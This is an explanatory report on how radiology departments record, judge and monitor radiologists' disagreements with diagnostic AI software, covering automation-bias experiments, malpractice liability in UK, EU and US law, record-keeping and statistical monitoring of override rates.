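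The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists believed they were testing different AI programs, but the researchers had chosen all the results. The results were the same each time and deliberately wrong for 12 X-rays, calling four cancers normal and eight clear X-rays abnormal. In the "keep" session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would be saved in the patient's file, and in the "delete" session that they would not. Three of the radiologists in the analysis had the "keep" session first and two had the "delete" session first. In the final session, the researchers again said the results would be saved, and a box outlined any area the supposed AI had called suspicious.

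The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had guessed that the study might be about the radiologists' behaviour. The table shows how often the other five made the wrong decision on the 12 X-rays.

| | No AI | Kept, no box | Deleted, no box | Kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up for a cancer that the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Follow-up for a clear X-ray that the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

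When the radiologists expected the AI result to stay on file, they followed its false alarms more often (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). They also missed more of the cancers that it had called normal, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict the AI if the disagreement will be on record. They assume that agreeing seems legally safer to radiologists.

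The evidence for this is weak. Five radiologists each reading eight X-rays give 40 readings per session, so the difference in false alarms is only about two readings. The study also made several comparisons, which makes a p-value of 0.03 weaker evidence. And most of the harm from wrong AI results remained when the radiologists expected those results to be deleted. Compared with the session without AI, false alarms rose by about 35 percentage points when the results were kept and by 29 points when they were deleted.

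Bernstein and colleagues argue that the effect may be larger in practice, because the radiologists in their experiment risked neither lawsuits nor harm to patients. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

Adding boxes to the X-rays may matter more than deleting the AI's results. When the results were kept, radiologists missed 33.0% of cancers in the session without boxes and 20.7% in the session with them (p = 0.04). The AI had called those X-rays normal, so none of them had a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images left the radiologists with more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times, so practice could also explain the improvement.

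### Deciding what to keep

Radiologists have no settled practice for storing AI output, and *AI for Radiology* (Tejani, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) lists this among their emerging challenges. Bahl and her colleagues do not save the marks from their ultrasound software because they feared confusing patients and having to justify every disagreement in their reports. Amy Patel, who runs a breast centre in Missouri, saves the marks from her ultrasound software because her practice uses them for audits.

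The imaging manager Mark Watts argues for deleting the software's marks on mammograms. When he drafted storage rules for a system of 19 hospitals, he decided that radiologists should see the marks but that the hospitals should not keep them. He calls the results of Bernstein and colleagues striking, which is too strong for a difference of about two readings. Deletion would also make most of the example record impossible to keep, and nobody could check whether the rejected mark had been right or whether the next version of the software still made it.

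A better compromise is to save every output with its version number, but keep the reasons for overrides and the adjudicators' notes in the quality log. The patient's report would mention a disagreement only if it could affect care. This would spare radiologists like Bahl from defending each override in the report, but it might not remove the pressure to agree. Bernstein and colleagues compared saving results in the patient's file with not saving them, so their experiment does not show how radiologists behave when the results go into a separate log. Radiologists may also worry that a court could obtain the log.

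If radiologists do feel pressure to agree with the AI, that pressure will distort the department's figures. Overrides may become rarer after the department starts saving AI output simply because radiologists are reluctant to disagree on record. To check for this, the department could have someone reread a sample of accepted flags from before and after the change.

Under-reporting is already a problem. At the congress that Carey covered, some attendees worried that others could use a recorded disagreement with AI against them. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and consultant, said that busy radiologists are unlikely to search documentation for a vendor's e-mail address to report a single case. He estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports, many of them harmless, but said that very few of these discrepancies are published. If reporting is voluntary,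 many disagreements will therefore go unrecorded, probably including a larger share of those that embarrass someone.

Asking radiologists for a reason only when they disagree with the AI adds little work. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, spending ten seconds on each of the roughly 1,790 disagreements over lung clots would have taken about five hours over five years, compared with about 150 hours for every AI output. Nodule software would trigger more requests, because it can differ from most reports in some way, as it did at Massachusetts General Hospital. A department with such a tool should ask for a reason only when the disputed nodule is large enough to affect the patient's care, because radiologists who are asked too often will soon start clicking the first reason on the menu.

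## How second reads and records affect legal liability

Suppose nobody had reviewed the 7 mm spot that the radiologist took for a vessel, and two years later the patient learned that it was a lung cancer that had spread. The patient's lawyer would probably discover that the software had marked the spot on the first scan, but the mark alone would not win the case. In both US and German law, a patient has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). UK law has the same basic requirements. Missing a nodule is not always a breach, because careful radiologists also miss them.

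The surest legal benefit of a second read is early correction. If a second radiologist corrects the report the next day, the patient has probably suffered little harm and has little to sue over. But a review system can also expose the hospital to liability. If the system flags a finding for a second read and the case then waits three weeks, the patient's lawyer can show that the hospital had a warning and broke its own rule about acting on it.

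| What happened | Radiologist | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist overrides a correct AI mark | Liable if the override was careless | May answer for an employee's carelessness, poor training or a missing review | Unlikely to be liable, because the software worked |
| Radiologist follows a wrong AI result | Liable if relying on it was careless | May also answer for choosing or monitoring the software badly | May be liable if the software was defective |

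### Negligence in the UK

English courts use the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. Under a later case, Bolitho, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. In its commentary, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects the Bolam test to remain central. In the example, a court would hear expert evidence on whether a responsible radiologist could have read the spot as a vessel, even with the software's mark on the screen.

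Radiologists also take a legal risk if they accept AI output without proper oversight or without understanding the tool. They could even be negligent for not using AI, and the statement gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at finding tumours.

An NHS trust has a non-delegable duty of care, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming defective software. It may be able to recover any damages it pays from the developer, most easily if the purchase contract includes an indemnity. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, expects far more claims against NHS organisations than against developers. Its indemnity covers employees who use AI to care for NHS patients, even in ways their employer has not approved. A radiologist employed by a trust would therefore not normally have to pay the damages.

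Some patients could still go uncompensated. If a radiologist reasonably relied on software that turned out to be wrong, Clyde & Co expect the defence to argue that nobody was negligent. The patient could then claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. But the Act fits poorly with software that is not part of a physical product, so it might cover a scanner with built-in AI but not a separate nodule program. The Medical Protection Society, which indemnifies doctors, raises the same problem in Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*.

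The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes extending the Act to software and AI systems. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so any new law is some way off.

### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes software in its definition of a product. A patient who sues under it has to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

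The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this wording in May 2026, but some summaries still give the wrong day. For example, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives "after December 9", which would leave a product first sold on 9 December under neither the new directive nor the old one. Software first sold in 2024 stays under the 1985 directive, even if the patient sues in 2030. A major update could complicate this if a court treats the updated software as a new product. This is another reason to record the version number.

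Member states must also write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late October, Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not yet published a draft law.

Several provisions matter for disagreements with AI:

- The manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else also made a mistake. If defective software missed a clot and the radiologist carelessly agreed with it, the patient could still claim the full amount from the manufacturer.
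- The manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- If a patient has a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
- Anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, which could include a hospital that builds its own AI.

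A missed clot would not by itself prove a defect. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect software with a stated sensitivity of 88% to find every clot.

Negligence claims against the radiologist or hospital still depend on national law. In Italy, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI new rights to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI. The UK may end up with two systems because Northern Ireland is due to adopt the new Directive, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

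### What mock jurors decided

In the United States, state law mostly governs malpractice. A jury commonly decides whether the radiologist was careless, after hearing expert witnesses hired by each side. Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment on keeping or deleting AI results, has worked with the law professor Brian Sheppard and others to test how jurors might view a radiologist's disagreement with AI.

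Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first experiment. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the others, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned its error rate.

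The second experiment, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), had 282 participants. In the scenario, a patient with stroke symptoms had a CT scan, which the AI correctly flagged as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

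| Source | Version of the brain-bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brown University | No AI | Just over 56% |
| Brown University | AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| Brown University | AI also missed the bleed, and participants knew its error rate | About a third |
| Brown University | AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |
| AJMC | AI found the bleed, radiologist read once with AI | 106 of 142 (75%) |
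| AJMC | AI found the bleed, radiologist read without AI and then with it | 74 of 140 (53%) |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had correctly flagged the scan, but reading the scan first without AI seems to have removed most of this effect. In the second experiment, the share of participants who sided with the patient was 22 percentage points lower with that first read, though with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33. Penn State announced that participants were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single read, but the published counts give 41%.

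The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of the software's negative results that are wrong. According to AJMC (2026), participants were also less likely to side with the patient when they knew the false discovery rate, the share of the software's flags that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

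Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that having radiologists read twice will take longer but will reduce their liability when they miss something. The evidence supports only the claim that it may reduce liability. The experiment does not show that the second reading helps patients, because the fictional patient suffered the same harm in both versions. In practice, a hospital would have to prove that the first reading took place, which requires a record of the radiologist's conclusion made before the AI output appeared.

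### What the experiments cannot show

The experiments presented a short story on a screen, whereas real jurors hear witnesses under cross-examination and have to agree on a verdict. A patient's lawyer would also challenge any error rate that the defence presented. Many claims settle or end before a jury hears them, and the experiments cannot show how a disagreement with AI affects the size of a settlement or the chance of being sued. Neither experiment included a second radiologist, so they do not show how jurors would react if a colleague had agreed with the radiologist's decision to override the AI.

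The results also may not apply where there is no jury. In Germany, judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore asked 248 German doctors, 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults to judge the same invented case. In it, a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

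When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults gave doctors who accepted the advice an average rating of 5.45 and those who rejected it 4.74. German doctors were more lenient overall, but the gap between their ratings was almost the same (6.03 and 5.31). When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, whether doctors accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to the ratings in any group.

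The German doctors' ratings suggest that jurors are not the only people who penalize doctors for rejecting AI advice, but the study is weaker evidence about radiology. A doctor who rejected AI advice to give the standard dose also gave nonstandard treatment, so the lower ratings may partly reflect the treatment. A radiologist who decides that a spot is a vessel is usually not departing from any standard. The average rating was above the midpoint of 4 in every group, so even the doctors who rejected standard advice were not judged clearly unreasonable.

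Decided cases would be better evidence, but Tacconelli and colleagues consider there to be too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. NHS Resolution also notes that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for doctors who use AI.

### Whether a written reason helps or hurts

Radiologists already worry about being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of the Society of Breast Imaging in which more than 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The Royal College of Radiologists reported in January 2026 that its members were uneasy about liability when using AI. Some see this worry as a reason not to record disagreements.

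The mock-juror experiments support part of this fear, because rejecting a correct AI flag clearly hurt the radiologist's defence. But the radiologist had written nothing about the flag, so participants were reacting to the flag itself. If a hospital saves its AI output, the flag will be on record whether or not the radiologist explains the override, so leaving out the reason would not hide the disagreement.

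A dated reason, such as "Vessel seen end-on, 9 March, 10:44", can help the defence. It shows that the radiologist looked at the mark and made a judgement before anyone knew how the case would turn out. An expert witness can say whether a careful radiologist might have made the same judgement. Without the note, the radiologist may have to explain, years later, a decision they do not remember, and the jury may suspect that they invented the explanation. NHS Resolution advises organisations to document reasons for both following and overriding AI.

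A written reason can also hurt the defence. If the log shows that the radiologist opened the AI output for one second and chose the first item on the menu, the patient's lawyer will point this out. Changing the reason after learning of the cancer would be worse than leaving it blank. Neither mock-juror experiment tested whether a written reason changes the verdict, so its value to the defence is plausible but unproven.

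Records of other patients may matter as much as the note. Correct overrides rarely lead to lawsuits, so a jury is likely to see only an override that went wrong. At Northwell, about six in seven AI-only findings were false, which a radiologist there could cite to show why rejecting a flag was often reasonable. The patient's lawyer could respond by citing the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, where radiologists accepted about 84% of flags, which suggests that they usually found the flags convincing.

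Deleting the AI output is a poor solution. It would remove evidence against a radiologist who rejected a correct flag, but also evidence in favour of one who missed an abnormality that the software missed too. A court may also penalise a hospital that destroys relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.

### Which records a court can obtain

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other unless a legal privilege protects them. These would normally include the images, the report, the saved AI output and the audit log showing when the radiologist opened that output. English courts also require the parties to disclose relevant documents, and patients can request their own data without suing. Many other European countries have traditionally required less disclosure. The new EU Product Liability Directive narrows this difference for claims against manufacturers, but its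 disclosure rules do not cover a hospital that is not a party to the case.

Whether a court can obtain the quality log depends on where the hospital is. US state laws protect peer review, in which doctors assess each other's work, but vary widely in scope. A 2004 amendment to Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse incidents that might be confidential elsewhere. Federal courts often do not recognise the state protections in cases involving federal law.

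The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 separately protects material that a hospital assembles for a listed patient safety organisation and reports to it. This protection does not cover the medical record or other original records, so a hospital cannot hide an AI output by copying it into a protected file.

England has no general privilege for peer review. A hospital can withhold an internal report if it was written mainly to prepare for litigation, but a quality log exists mainly to improve care. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords ordered a railway to hand over its internal report on a fatal accident because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. Hospitals in England should therefore assume that a court could read their quality logs.

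### Where to keep each record

Keeping everything in a protected file can hurt the defense, because in some US states the privilege also stops the hospital from using the contents. If a radiologist's reason for overriding the AI, such as "vessel seen end-on", is recorded only in a peer review file, the radiologist may be unable to show it to the jury. The quality log should therefore have two parts. The first would hold facts recorded during routine work, including the reasons for overrides, and the hospital would treat it as an ordinary business record. The second would hold the review itself, protected wherever the law allows.

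| Information | Where to keep it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI output, version, and times of arrival and opening | PACS and ordinary hospital records | A court can probably obtain them anyway, and either side may need them |
| Disagreement that could affect care, with the reason | Patient's report | The next doctor needs it |
| Reason for any other override | Ordinary part of the log | The radiologist can use it in their defence |
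| Correction after review | Dated addendum, with the original report preserved | It shows what the treating doctor knew and when |
| Reviewers' comments on a colleague, and individual error rates | Protected part of the log | Reviewers can be frank where the law protects them |
| The software's overall error rates | Summary outside the protected part | The hospital can present them in court |

A hospital should have its own lawyers check this division, because mixing the two parts could weaken the protection. Even in the protected part, reviewers should write what they saw and avoid words such as "negligent", because negligence is a legal conclusion that one radiologist cannot reach from an image.

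### Telling the patient about a miss

When a review finds a miss that changes care, the hospital should tell the treating doctor and the patient, whatever the legal risk. The patient with the 7 mm nodule needs another scan and won't understand the appointment without knowing why the report changed. Many patients can also read their reports online, and hearing about a missed nodule from a doctor is better than finding it in an addendum.

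The legal minimum for what patients must be told varies by jurisdiction. In England, the duty of candour requires healthcare providers to tell patients about safety incidents above a certain threshold of harm, and to apologise. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. In the United States, Pennsylvania requires hospitals to disclose serious events to patients in writing within seven days. Most states keep some apologies out of evidence, but many protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. A nodule finding corrected the next day might not reach these thresholds, but the patient would still need to know.

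The doctor should tell the patient what the first report missed, how the new finding changes the patient's care, and whether the delay did any harm. If the software marked the nodule and the radiologist rejected the mark, the doctor should say so when explaining how the hospital found the mistake. Otherwise, the patient may learn about the mark later from the records and could reasonably suspect that the hospital concealed it. The doctor does not need to repeat the reviewers' comments about the radiologist.

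Most reviews will confirm the original report, and the hospital does not need to contact those patients. If the reviewers cannot agree and the uncertainty justifies another scan, the hospital should tell the patient that the finding is uncertain rather than that someone made a mistake.

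## Finding problems in the pattern of disagreements

A single override is weak evidence about the radiologist or the software, because either could have been wrong that day. At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, Hugh Harvey argued that trends matter more than single cases. According to Carey, he said that a department has an AI problem if all its radiologists consistently disagree with the AI, but if only one keeps disagreeing, "then maybe you have a problem with that radiologist".

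### Is it the software or the reader?

When many radiologists contradict the software on the same case, they are usually right. Pauling and colleagues tested fracture software on children with brittle bone disease and found 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with it. The radiologists were right in 76 of these (88%), including all 26 in which seven disagreed.

In routine work, however, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so a department sees its radiologists rejecting different flags rather than the same one. They may reject many flags even when the software works as its maker promised, because most flags are false when a disease is rare. The department may then need to change the threshold or use the software on a different group of patients, rather than have it repaired.

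A lone dissenter is harder to interpret. They may be making more mistakes than their colleagues, or they may be the only one resisting automation bias. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the median radiologist rejected no flags by the fifth year, so anyone who correctly rejected a few false ones would have stood out. A dissenter may also read harder scans, such as those of very sick patients who cannot hold their breath.

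A normal agreement rate does not show that a reader is accurate. In the Singapore mammography study by Goh and colleagues, consultants agreed with the software on 84.1% of readings and junior residents on 81.4%, a gap few departments would notice. Yet the juniors were wrong and the software right on about 12% of all their readings, compared with 9% for the consultants. In 60% of the juniors' disagreements with the software, the junior had missed a cancer that the software caught.

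Harvey's rule is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but not for deciding who is at fault.

### Sorting the disagreements

The department should calculate disagreement rates separately for each AI tool, software version, scanner, patient group and reader, because a problem with one scanner may barely change the overall rate. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* (2026) quotes Harvey explaining that, in drift, the software stays fixed while the data around it change.

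In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists gives two examples of problems that sorting by version can reveal. At one breast screening site, an upgrade to the mammography system's software tripled the AI's recall rate to nearly half of all examinations, although the AI itself had not changed. In the other, a vendor updated a tool that measures lung nodules. The old and new versions disagreed about the number of nodules on 80% of scans, and in about 20% of patients the measurements differed enough to change follow-up.

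UK departments should already have some of the dates they need to spot such changes. Since October 2024, regulations have required them to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must include the software's current version and year of installation. The year isn't precise enough for finding the cause of a sudden change, so departments should record the exact date, and do the same for scanner updates.

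For each group, the department needs two rates: the share of flags that radiologists reject, and the share of unflagged scans on which they report the finding. Combining them can be misleading. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found a combined disagreement rate of 4.1% for scans from outside the emergency department and 3.0% for emergency scans. But radiologists rejected 17.2% and 15.9% of flags respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judged by the combined rate, a radiologist who mostly read non-emergency scans would seem more sceptical than they were.

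Overall agreement also looks impressive when disease is rare. In the same data, the software flagged 10.7% of scans and radiologists reported clots on 10.5%, and they agreed on 96.7%. Two readers who picked scans at random at those rates would still agree on 81%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa here is about 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, which examined a tool for detecting brain bleeds at a UK teleradiology company, reports kappa alongside separate agreement rates for positive and negative scans. Kappa measures only agreement, so it cannot show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed.

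### Comparing one reader with the department

Suppose a department's radiologists reject 16% of flags on average, and one of them rejects 30%. Whether this is unusual depends on how many flags that radiologist has seen. A common test sets a limit three standard errors above the average:

**upper limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Here p is the department's rejection rate and n is the number of flags the radiologist has seen. With 100 flags, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points and the limit is 27%, so a radiologist who has rejected 30 of them is above it. With 20 flags, the limit is about 41%, so a radiologist who has rejected 6 of them, also 30%, is well below it.

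An average radiologist would reject at least 6 of 20 flags by chance about 9% of the time, but would reject at least 30 of 100 only about once in 3,000 times. In a department with 40 radiologists, three or four would probably reject at least 6 of 20 even if all 40 were equally likely to reject a flag.

A lower limit could identify radiologists who accept too many flags, but this would take even longer. If the average rejection rate is 16%, a radiologist who has never rejected a flag falls below the lower limit only after seeing 48 flags.

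These numbers build up slowly at the volumes Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reported. The software flagged 10.7% of scans, which gives the following waiting times.

| Radiologist | Scans per month | Flags per month | Time to 20 flags | Time to 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 years | 14.5 years |
| Mean | 10.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 95th percentile | 30.3 | 3.2 | 6 months | 2.6 years |

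The real waits would be longer, because about one scan in seven had no AI output and the monthly averages leave out months when a radiologist read none of these scans. Probably only about 20 of the 169 radiologists in the comparison saw 100 flags during the five years.

Together, however, the radiologists saw roughly 100 flags a month, so the hospital system could have noticed a large change in the software's behaviour within a month or two. A fair comparison of individual radiologists would have taken years, which is a reason to monitor the software first. A smaller hospital might have to wait longer to notice such a change, or compare its results with other hospitals' through a shared registry such as the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI.

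A department can compare readers sooner by pooling flags from several tools, as long as it compares each radiologist with the average for the same tool. Suppose colleagues usually reject 16% of embolism flags and 50% of nodule flags, and a radiologist has seen 20 embolism flags and 80 nodule flags. The expected number of rejections is 3.2 plus 40, or about 43, and the upper limit is about 57. Rejecting 50 of the 100 flags would therefore be unremarkable, even though 50% is far above the average for embolism flags. If the department knows which scans are hard, it can adjust for them in the same way, for instance by using separate averages for intensive care patients.

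### Charting the rates over time

A control chart plots a rate at regular intervals, with a line at its usual level and limits above and below it. Radiology departments already use such charts for other purposes. *Improving Diagnostic Accuracy for Distinguishing Buckle Fractures From Other Distal Radius Fractures* describes a hospital team that charted the monthly accuracy of its reports on children's wrist fractures and marked when it introduced each change. A department monitoring AI could mark software and scanner updates the same way.

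With 100 flags a month and a usual rejection rate of 16%, the limits are 5% and 27%. A jump to 35% would probably cross the upper limit at once, but a lasting rise to 22% would stay below it in most months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, persistent changes because it adds up deviations from the usual rate, case by case.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used CUSUM charts to follow eight readers at two NHS trusts. Each reader reviewed AI results for 180 old chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months, and accepted or rejected each result. At one site, the expected acceptance rate was 70%, so each acceptance moved a reader's line up by 0.3 and each rejection moved it down by 0.7. A reader who accepted 80 of 100 results would finish at +10, because 80 is ten more than the expected 70.

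Acceptance rose at that site from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the study's statistical model. It did not rise at the other site. But no individual reader crossed the control limits at either site, and one reader at the first site became less likely to accept the AI's results. The readers at the first site were senior trainees who fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call work. Those at the other site were mostly experienced radiographers with dedicated time. Workload may explain the difference, but four readers per site are too few to establish this. Some of the study's authors also work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring platform.

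The platform separately monitored how often the software reported each finding, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Its charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. This method doesn't require an expert to judge the results, and it can reveal drift even if radiologists accept all of them. But each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a department that ran 20 of them should expect about one false alarm even if the software is stable.

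In the trial, the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers lost one site's data on the images and the AI's findings because they extracted it too late. A department that wants to compare this year with last year has to keep the data long enough to do so.

Few departments seem to do anything this systematic. The 16 radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* commonly reviewed past cases by hand but rarely used automated or statistical methods. They also said they lacked resources. A monthly spreadsheet with the number of flags and rejections for each tool would be a realistic start.

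### Re-reading cases and using known answers

A chart can show that a rate has changed or that a reader is unusual, but somebody has to look at scans to find out why. For the radiologist who rejected 30 of 100 flags, the department could collect those 30 scans, 30 whose flags the radiologist accepted, and similar numbers of each from colleagues. It should add some unflagged scans so that reviewers do not expect a clot every time. The reviewers would read all the scans without seeing names, reports or AI marks.

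| What the reviewers find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The radiologist rejected many real clots | The radiologist is missing clots or is too sceptical of the software |
| The radiologist mainly rejected false flags, and colleagues accepted many false flags | The colleagues defer to the software too readily |
| The radiologist mainly rejected false flags, and colleagues accepted few | The radiologist's scans produce more false flags |

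Without the accepted flags, the department could not tell the last two explanations apart.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a radiologist and a reviewer each make independent errors on 10% of yes-or-no cases, they will disagree on 18%. Counting every disagreement as the radiologist's error would make the radiologist's error rate look nearly twice as high as it is. Adding a second reviewer, and a third when the first two disagree, would reduce this problem for the small number of scans involved.

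The department runs a fixed set of scans with confirmed diagnoses through each new version of the software to help show whether its results have changed. If the results are the same but radiologists now reject more flags, the cause is more likely to be a change in the patients, scanners or radiologists than in the software. The set needs new scans after any scanner update, because scans from before the update cannot show problems with the new images.

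A mammography tool in Moscow went through five rounds of calibration testing before the city's health insurance system began paying for its use in January 2023. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* also reports 8,406 feedback responses from 33 users, who disagreed with the tool in 20.8% of them. Such feedback can point to errors that a test set misses, but a change in the disagreement rate could come from the users as easily as from the tool.

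Test cases can also measure automation bias if some of them come with deliberately wrong AI results. The department should use these in training sessions, never on the live worklist, where a wrong result could harm a patient. The Royal College of Radiologists already recommends offline training in which staff practise overriding incorrect results. Recording how often staff accept those results would take little extra effort, although staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

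### Learning or deference

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that the share of flags rejected fell from about 30% to 12%, which could reflect either learning or deference to the software. To see how to tell the two apart, suppose the software produces 100 flags a year, 90 that show real clots and 10 that are false.

| | First year | Second year, after learning | Second year, after deference |
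|---|---|---|---|
| Flags rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Real clots rejected | 21 | 3 | 8 |
| False flags rejected | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| False flags accepted | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Radiologists who learn stop rejecting real clots but still catch false flags, while those who defer reject fewer flags of both kinds. The department has to re-read accepted flags as well as rejected ones to tell which is happening. It needs to re-read most of the 88 accepted flags from the second year, because a sample of ten might contain no false flags in either case.

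Deference also reduces wrong decisions in this example, from 22 to 14, because the software is usually right. A department could easily mistake this for learning. If an update later made half of the flags false, radiologists who accept nearly everything would accept most of the false flags too. The disagreement rate would stay low, and the department could not use it to detect the problem.

Recording radiologists' opinions before they see the AI output would provide more direct evidence. The department could then count how often they changed a correct opinion to match a wrong output, and a wrong opinion to match a correct output. Learning should make the first kind of change rarer, whereas deference should make both more common.

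Data on whether radiologists opened or examined the output are less conclusive, since a radiologist can look at a mark without thinking about it. In the system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the log recorded every look at the flagged image as lasting exactly one minute, so a glance and a careful examination looked the same in the data. Luis and colleagues likewise caution that, without verified diagnoses, rising agreement may reflect either well-founded trust or automation bias.

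The rate may also fall because a new version of the software produces fewer false flags. The department should run its test cases before drawing conclusions about the radiologists.

### Scored peer review and peer learning

Radiologists reviewed each other's work long before AI arrived, and many departments did so with scores. In RADPEER, an American College of Radiology programme, a radiologist who reads a new scan also looks at the previous one and scores the earlier report from 1 to 4 by how far they agree with it. As *Quality care and safety know no borders* explains, the programme lets radiologists compare themselves confidentially with their peers. It also provides the evidence of competence that payers and regulators want.

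The scores may not measure much. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, a pilot study of a similar scoring system, reviewers found discrepancies in six of 611 radiographs and none of 385 mammograms, far too few to compare radiologists. The true error rate could have been that low, but reviewers may also have been reluctant to give a colleague a bad score. Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* that nearly 20 years of scoring had not been shown to measure performance validly or to have a meaningful impact.

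In an alternative called peer learning, radiologists review one another's cases, give constructive feedback and learn from mistakes as a group, without grading individuals. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes how this works in one abdominal imaging department. Radiologists submit cases, some of them mandatory, and a committee of colleagues meets monthly to discuss those that others could learn from. The programme is explicitly non-punitive but still meets the peer review requirements of accrediting bodies.

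The evidence for peer learning is encouraging but limited. ARRS's *Electronic Peer Learning Tool Shown to Outperform Traditional Peer Review* (2018) describes a six-month comparison at an academic hospital that performed more than 620,000 examinations a year. Radiology Business' *New peer learning tool outperforms traditional peer review in radiology department* reports that the peer learning tool produced more clinically significant feedback and more potential learning opportunities than scored review. *Peer learning in emergency radiology* reports that a department found more errors when it discussed 5 to 15 cases at each videoconference than it had with peer review. Neither result shows that radiologists went on to make fewer mistakes or that patients did better.

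Peer learning suits disagreements with AI because the most instructive cases are not always errors. In the emergency radiology programme, 46% of the selected cases involved something a radiologist had failed to see, but 17% were "great calls". A department could count correct overrides of the AI as great calls, so that radiologists see when doubting the software was justified as well as when it detected something a radiologist had missed.

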